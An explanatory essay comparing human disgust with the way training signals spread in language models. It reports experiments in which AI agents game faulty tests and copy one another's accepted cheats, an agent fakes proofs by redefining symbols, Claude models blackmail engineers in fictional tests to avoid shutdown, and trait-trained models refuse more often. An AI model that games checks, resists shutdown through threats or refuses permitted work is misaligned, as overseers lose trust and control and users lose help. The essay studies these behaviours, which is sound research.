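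Sofroniew and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model adapts its inherited emotion concepts to guide its behaviour as an assistant. That would be a closer parallel to co-option than overrefusal is. But the emotion vectors were already related to which activities the base model preferred, so some of this use may predate assistant training.

### What reward does to a model

Someone who eats spoiled meat feels sick and learns to avoid it. Because the nausea is unpleasant, it also gives them a reason to avoid the meat. A reward in AI training likewise changes how a model behaves, but it need not give the model a reason to behave that way.

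In reinforcement learning, the model usually doesn't see its reward, and it doesn't have to want high reward for training to work. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that people often confuse what changes an agent with what the agent wants.

Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" describes someone who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the agent's network led it to pick up the rubbish. The agent may later learn what the button does. But training has strengthened only its habits concerning rubbish, so knowing about the button doesn't automatically make the agent want to press it.

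In the simple model of reinforcement learning, a reward also has little in common with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. The push on a feature is its covariance with the reward, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the push. For example, if accurate answers score 1 and inaccurate ones 0, subtracting 1 from each changes the scores to 0 and −1. Accurate answers are no longer rewarded and inaccurate ones are now punished, but the push on every feature stays the same. A person would notice the difference between getting a sweet for a good answer and being made to feel sick for a bad one.

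The main objection is that a model could still come to aim for reward. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a model which understands its training might learn to do whatever scores well. That strategy works on every task, including those where the scoring is wrong and an honest model would lose points. The agent in Turner's example has no incentive to think about the button, because putting away rubbish always earns reward. Byrnes thinks this depends on the kind of learner, and expects that if a brain-like agent keeps updating its desires, they will match its reward more and more closely.

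Some models respond to information about how their work will be graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one incorrect test, which every correct program failed. Vaid told them not to write special rules for particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

When Vaid added a sentence telling agents working alone that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group that didn't get the sentence and had no other agents' work to copy, 4 of 68 cheated.

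Acceptance didn't change the agents' weights, so the sentence affected them only as information. They may have wanted their programs accepted or, as Vaid interprets it, they may have taken the sentence as permission to cheat. Either way, a model can change its behaviour because of what it knows about the scoring, even if reward isn't its goal.

A model therefore doesn't necessarily dislike what its developers have penalised, or go out of its way to avoid it as the villagers avoid outsiders. The claim about attachment doesn't require it to do either, because in the update rule from the village example, a weight changes when a signal and a feature occur together, whether or not the learner feels anything.

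### Looking inside and starting again

Researchers can change a model more precisely than they can change a person. A filthy desk, for example, may annoy people as well as disgust them. In one task, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to add up a long list of numbers faster than an honest program could. Claude cheated 30 per cent of the time without steering, every time when they added a moderate amount of the "desperate" vector, and never when they subtracted the same amount.

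The steered model's writing showed no clear sign of desperation, so reading its answers alone wouldn't have revealed what caused the cheating. Looking inside a model can reveal things that its text doesn't, but it can also mislead. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a detector to recognise a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it. In test dialogues, it identified hidden emotions 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues, which is the same kind of mistake as the villagers' reaction to outsiders.

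Developers can also repeat a training run with one thing changed, as Golechha and colleagues did when they disabled the flaws in the scoring. Nobody can repeat human evolution without cheaters, or a person's childhood with parents who never grimace. But pretraining is slow and much harder to repeat than fine-tuning, so the source of a habit that began in pretraining will be harder to find. A single comparison also may not be enough, because runs differ by chance.

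Because of these tools, the persistence of disgust in people is a poor guide to how long a known fault must last in a model. The tools help less with faults nobody has noticed, as OpenAI found with its goblins.

### Copying from one another

People learn much of what disgusts them from other people, including their parents. Language models can also pick up habits from one another, but how long a habit lasts depends on how the model acquired it.

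When developers train a model on another model's answers, they change its weights, and the change lasts until further training alters it. Goblin metaphors probably reached GPT-5.5 this way. A model can also copy something it reads during a task, but this doesn't change its weights, and it may not repeat the behaviour once the text is gone.

Vaid's experiments show how strong this second kind of copying can be. Agents working in teams could open a shared record of programs that others had submitted, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The automatic check accepted cheats, because they passed the faulty test, and rejected correct programs. The table shows how often agents from three OpenAI models cheated for different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

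| Model | No cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Models therefore do not always copy a cheat they can see, and differences in training may explain why some do not.

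Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But 68 per cent is still high, and approval can't explain why 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. The cheats also showed agents how to pass a test that every correct program failed. Seeing others fail seems to have some effect of its own, since 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none of those who had seen no earlier work did.

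Cheating also spread when no program had a label. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. In the first round after the cheat, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

In these experiments, agents copied a forbidden act, whereas people who share moral disgust copy a condemnation of one. A warning from an honest teammate is a closer parallel to shared disgust. In teams whose records had no labels, a warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Warnings worked much less well when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 82 per cent of warned agents still cheated when the record had that label,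 compared with 20 per cent when it had none.

The effect faded when agents could no longer see the earlier work. Vaid gave some agents a new problem with an empty record but let them continue the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

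A villager who copies a neighbour's grimace keeps the habit, but an agent that copies another agent in one conversation starts the next with the same weights as before. Rapid copying between agents is therefore not evidence that the behaviour is entrenched. It also doesn't show that a training signal has generalized, because the agents were responding to something they had just read.

A shared library can keep a cheat available to agents without any training. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One discovered that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

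Training on such records could make the habit last, though Vaid leaves open whether it would cause lasting misalignment. The way developers choose examples could make the problem worse. A developer might reasonably fine-tune only on accepted programs, but on Vaid's problems nearly all of those would be cheats, because every correct program fails the faulty test.

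## Is a signal that spreads beyond its purpose a mistake?

Calling a reaction misplaced assumes that it has a proper place. Nobody chose one for disgust, so a person who is disgusted by a swindler isn't going against any designer's wishes. If moral disgust is a mistake, it must be because it serves people badly.

Developers do have intentions, and people can judge a model's habits against them. OpenAI wanted a playful style and got a model that kept mentioning goblins. But a habit the developer intended can still be bad, and one that nobody planned can be good. For example, a chatbot that flatters lonely users into paying for more conversation may be doing what its developer intended. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish the goal that developers specify, the goal they intend and the correct goal.

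### Disgust as a moral guide

In the 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued against human cloning partly on the grounds that it revolts people. The philosopher Alexandra Plakias quotes his description of disgust as "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". In his view, people can sense that something violates what they rightly value before they can explain why.

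Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, object that what seems obviously revolting depends on when and where a person grew up. Americans once defended laws against interracial marriage by appealing to purity, and now those laws disgust people. Disgust has supported both sides, so the feeling alone can't show which is right. Disgust might still be a reason to stop and look for an argument, but the argument has to justify the conclusion.

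The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks disgust should have no positive role in moral or legal judgement, although she thinks anger and guilt can have one. Like many critics, she worries that people treat those who disgust them as less than human. Clark and Fessler reply that most of the evidence for this comes from case studies and history. In one of the few experiments, researchers divided people into arbitrary groups, and disgust made participants associate the other group more strongly with animals. But another study found that anger and fear also contribute to dehumanisation. This finding weakens the case for singling out disgust, though it doesn't show that disgust is a safe basis for law.

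Kelly, in *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, objects that disgust raises many false alarms even about germs, and he sees no reason to expect it to do better with morality. A fear of contamination helps people avoid disease, but it also makes them worry irrationally about moral taint. He concludes that disgust never justifies a moral judgement, even when the judgement is correct. Someone might feel disgust at every wrong act and no other, but we would need some other standard of right and wrong to know that.

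Sirgiovanni writes in *Is Moral Disgust Good or Bad?* that most scholars of disgust side with the critics. Clark and Fessler defend disgust as a low-risk way to uphold norms. Grimacing at a cheat and turning away shows disapproval with less risk of a fight than an angry confrontation. Bystanders who each object in private can then see that others object too, and the cheat may back down. But Clark and Fessler accept that disgust can support any norm, so it can serve bad causes as well as good ones.

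Plakias also treats disgust as a signal, but one with a narrower purpose. People copy one another, so someone who sees others dropping litter is more likely to drop some too. By showing disgust, a person tells onlookers not to join in. In Plakias's account, disgust fits an act if the act breaks a norm that the disgusted person holds and other people might copy it. Disgust at homosexuality fails this test, even for someone who holds a norm against it, because sexual orientation doesn't spread by imitation.

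Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, doubts that social behaviour is enough like a disease for this account to work. As Plakias reports the objection, most behaviour that people disapprove of is somewhat contagious, yet only a little of it disgusts them. Plakias answers that punishment already limits the spread of many offences, which leaves disgust for those that go unpunished. If so, disgust at an offence should weaken once the law starts to punish it, which researchers could test.

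Kelly and Plakias disagree less than they seem to. Kelly denies that a feeling of disgust is evidence that an act is wrong. Plakias holds that people judge the act first and that their disgust communicates the judgement. Disgust could be poor evidence and still be a useful way to discourage others from imitating the act.

### Whether its origin discredits a reaction

Kelly's case against disgust is an evolutionary debunking argument, which uses the evolutionary origin of a belief or value to challenge its justification. Dale and Saad illustrate how such arguments work with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it and should look it up. Evolutionary debunking arguments claim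 that natural selection, like the pill, shaped people's values without regard to whether those values were correct.

A reaction can be reliable even when it does something it didn't evolve to do. Human eyes evolved long before writing, but people read reliably because teachers correct their mistakes. The philosopher James Hutton argues that people can gain moral knowledge even through emotions that often mislead them, as long as they watch for signs that a particular feeling is wrong.

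Kelly agrees that an evolutionary explanation doesn't automatically discredit a reaction. His argument depends on particular features of disgust, such as its readiness to raise false alarms, that suit avoiding infection but not judging people. In the earlier example of doubtful meat, a one in two hundred chance of infection was enough to justify throwing a meal away. If condemning an innocent person is as bad as letting a guilty one go, condemnation makes sense only when guilt is more likely than not. A reaction that used the same threshold for people as for meat would therefore condemn them at a hundredth of the probability it should require. The mistake would also harm the accused, whereas a person who throws away good meat loses only their own dinner.

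This argument shows what would go wrong if the setting for germs carried over to morality, but it doesn't show that the setting does carry over. People might learn to be more careful about feeling disgust at a person than at a piece of meat. Supporting the argument would take evidence about how often moral disgust is mistaken, which is hard to collect while people disagree about which acts are wrong.

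Some debunking arguments apply to much more than disgust. If evolution also shaped compassion and the sense of fairness, the same reasoning seems to discredit them too, along with most reasons for objecting to disgust. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the reasoning proves too much.

Dale and Saad argue that AI developers must take these arguments seriously even if they are unsound, because a capable AI system may come across them and change its values. A system that first encountered them after training could change in ways nobody had tested. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could train a highly capable system to ignore such arguments, and they expect that a system that accepted them all would quickly become misaligned.

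Training a system to accept only good arguments could also go wrong. In one of their examples, an AI accepts the argument that people favour their own species because of a tribal bias, then discards other values that grew out of tribal feelings, perhaps including the importance of friends and family. No experiment has shown this happening, but the example is a clear case of a lesson spreading for a bad reason, because values that may share an origin don't necessarily share the same fault.

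### Training that depends on spread

Developers can't write a training example for every situation a model will meet, so they depend on good behaviour spreading to new situations. Emergent misalignment shows how far bad behaviour can spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour can also spread widely.

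They chose fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a good answer meant helping someone come off a medication safely, and in another it meant introducing a risky equipment update in stages. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria.

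The researchers used these conversations for 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning and ordinary tasks for the other 95 per cent. A baseline model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, all on ordinary tasks. On new conversations about the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The researchers also compared the two models on 53 separately built evaluations of things like deception, cheating and medical advice.

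Two further runs changed what was in the 5 per cent. One used only conversations about health. The other kept the conversations from all twelve fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits.

| Conversations | Reward | Evaluations | Result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve fields | Traits | 53 | Better on 44; average gain 9.1 points |
| Health only | Traits | 19, outside health | Better on 17; average gain 11.3 points |
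| All twelve fields | General helpfulness | 10 | No significant improvement on any |

The health-only run is the strongest evidence of spread. On programming tasks that no honest program could complete, the model scored 40 per cent for avoiding cheating, compared with 13.6 per cent for the baseline. The signal's spread greatly improved the model's behaviour on these tasks, though the score suggests that cheating was still common. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this kind of transfer surprised them at first and partly inspired the study.

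The helpfulness run shows that the reward made the difference, since the same conversations had no clear effect without it. The results were less encouraging on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, where the average gain was only 3.6 points. That implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only when a model can detect that it is being tested, although the two groups of evaluations also measure different things.

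The trait-trained model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations and from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions that both models answered.

The new behaviour was fairly hard to undo. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait-trained model also resisted fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. But any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, so we can't tell from that comparison whether the traits were responsible. This persistence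 is welcome only because the behaviour is good, and Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that unwanted characters could become locked in too.

In fictional test scenarios, some of Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed engineers to prevent their own shutdown. To fix this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This lowered the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and its reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

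The researchers then tried examples that looked much less like the tests. In these, a user faced a moral dilemma and asked Claude for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, wanted to know how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such advice cut misconduct to about 1 per cent. Examples that resembled the tests took about 85 million tokens to get the same result.

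The advice also improved Claude's general behaviour more, as measured by a broader automated assessment. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. Rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways, so this doesn't prove that the reasons alone produced the benefit.

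Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards favour cheating. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

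### A test of shared reasons

Anthropic's advice data worked better than examples that closely resembled the tests, which suggests that distance from the training cases isn't the problem. It is more useful to ask whether a new case shares the reason for the original signal. Pathogen disgust protects people from infection, and refusals protect them from harm. Each signal can spread to cases that share its reason or to cases that don't, which gives four kinds of case.

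| | Looks like the original cases | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the reason | Rotten fish, after rotten meat; a reworded request for help with a burglary | Clear water that contains sewage; a harmful request in innocent words |
| Doesn't share the reason | Fudge shaped like faeces; the Python question | A healthy outsider; a school mathematics problem |

The reaction should spread to everything in the first row and nothing in the second. To check this in a model, developers need to test it on harmless requests that look dangerous and dangerous requests that look harmless. A test set that gets steadily less like the training data would measure how far a habit has spread, but not whether it has spread to the right cases.

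Disgust at gay couples fails the test. Sex can spread infections whatever the partners' orientation, so being gay is not itself a reason for a defence against infection to react. Plakias points out that the reaction also fails if the reason for moral disgust is to discourage imitation.

Disgust at a swindler is harder to judge. It is a mistake if the purpose of disgust is to avoid infection, but it may not be if the purpose is to protect norms, since people who see fraud go unpunished may try it themselves. Even people who agree that disgust should protect important norms can disagree about whether cloning violates one.

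In OpenAI's health-only run, the spread from medicine to programming is not a mistake. A model should admit when it is unsure about a diagnosis because a patient may rely on what it says. Although medicine and programming have almost nothing in common, code that only appears to work can mislead a programmer in the same way.

Some of the extra refusals in OpenAI's main run might be mistakes. In 1,000 everyday conversations, the trait-trained model would refuse about 27 times and the baseline about 15. The 12 additional refusals are good if those requests carried the kind of risk that justified caution in training, and bad if they only sounded risky. The refusal rate isn't enough to tell which, so someone would have to read the requests.

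Passing the test also doesn't show that the original reason was good. If a developer trained a shopping assistant to recommend the most profitable products, the habit could spread to new products for the same reason and still be bad for customers. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that their fifteen traits don't settle which values AI should have, and that society needs to deliberate about this. Openness to correction, for example, is valuable when the person correcting a model is right, but less so when that person wants help with a fraud. Two people could approve of every example in the training data and still disagree about a new case, because they had different reasons for approving.
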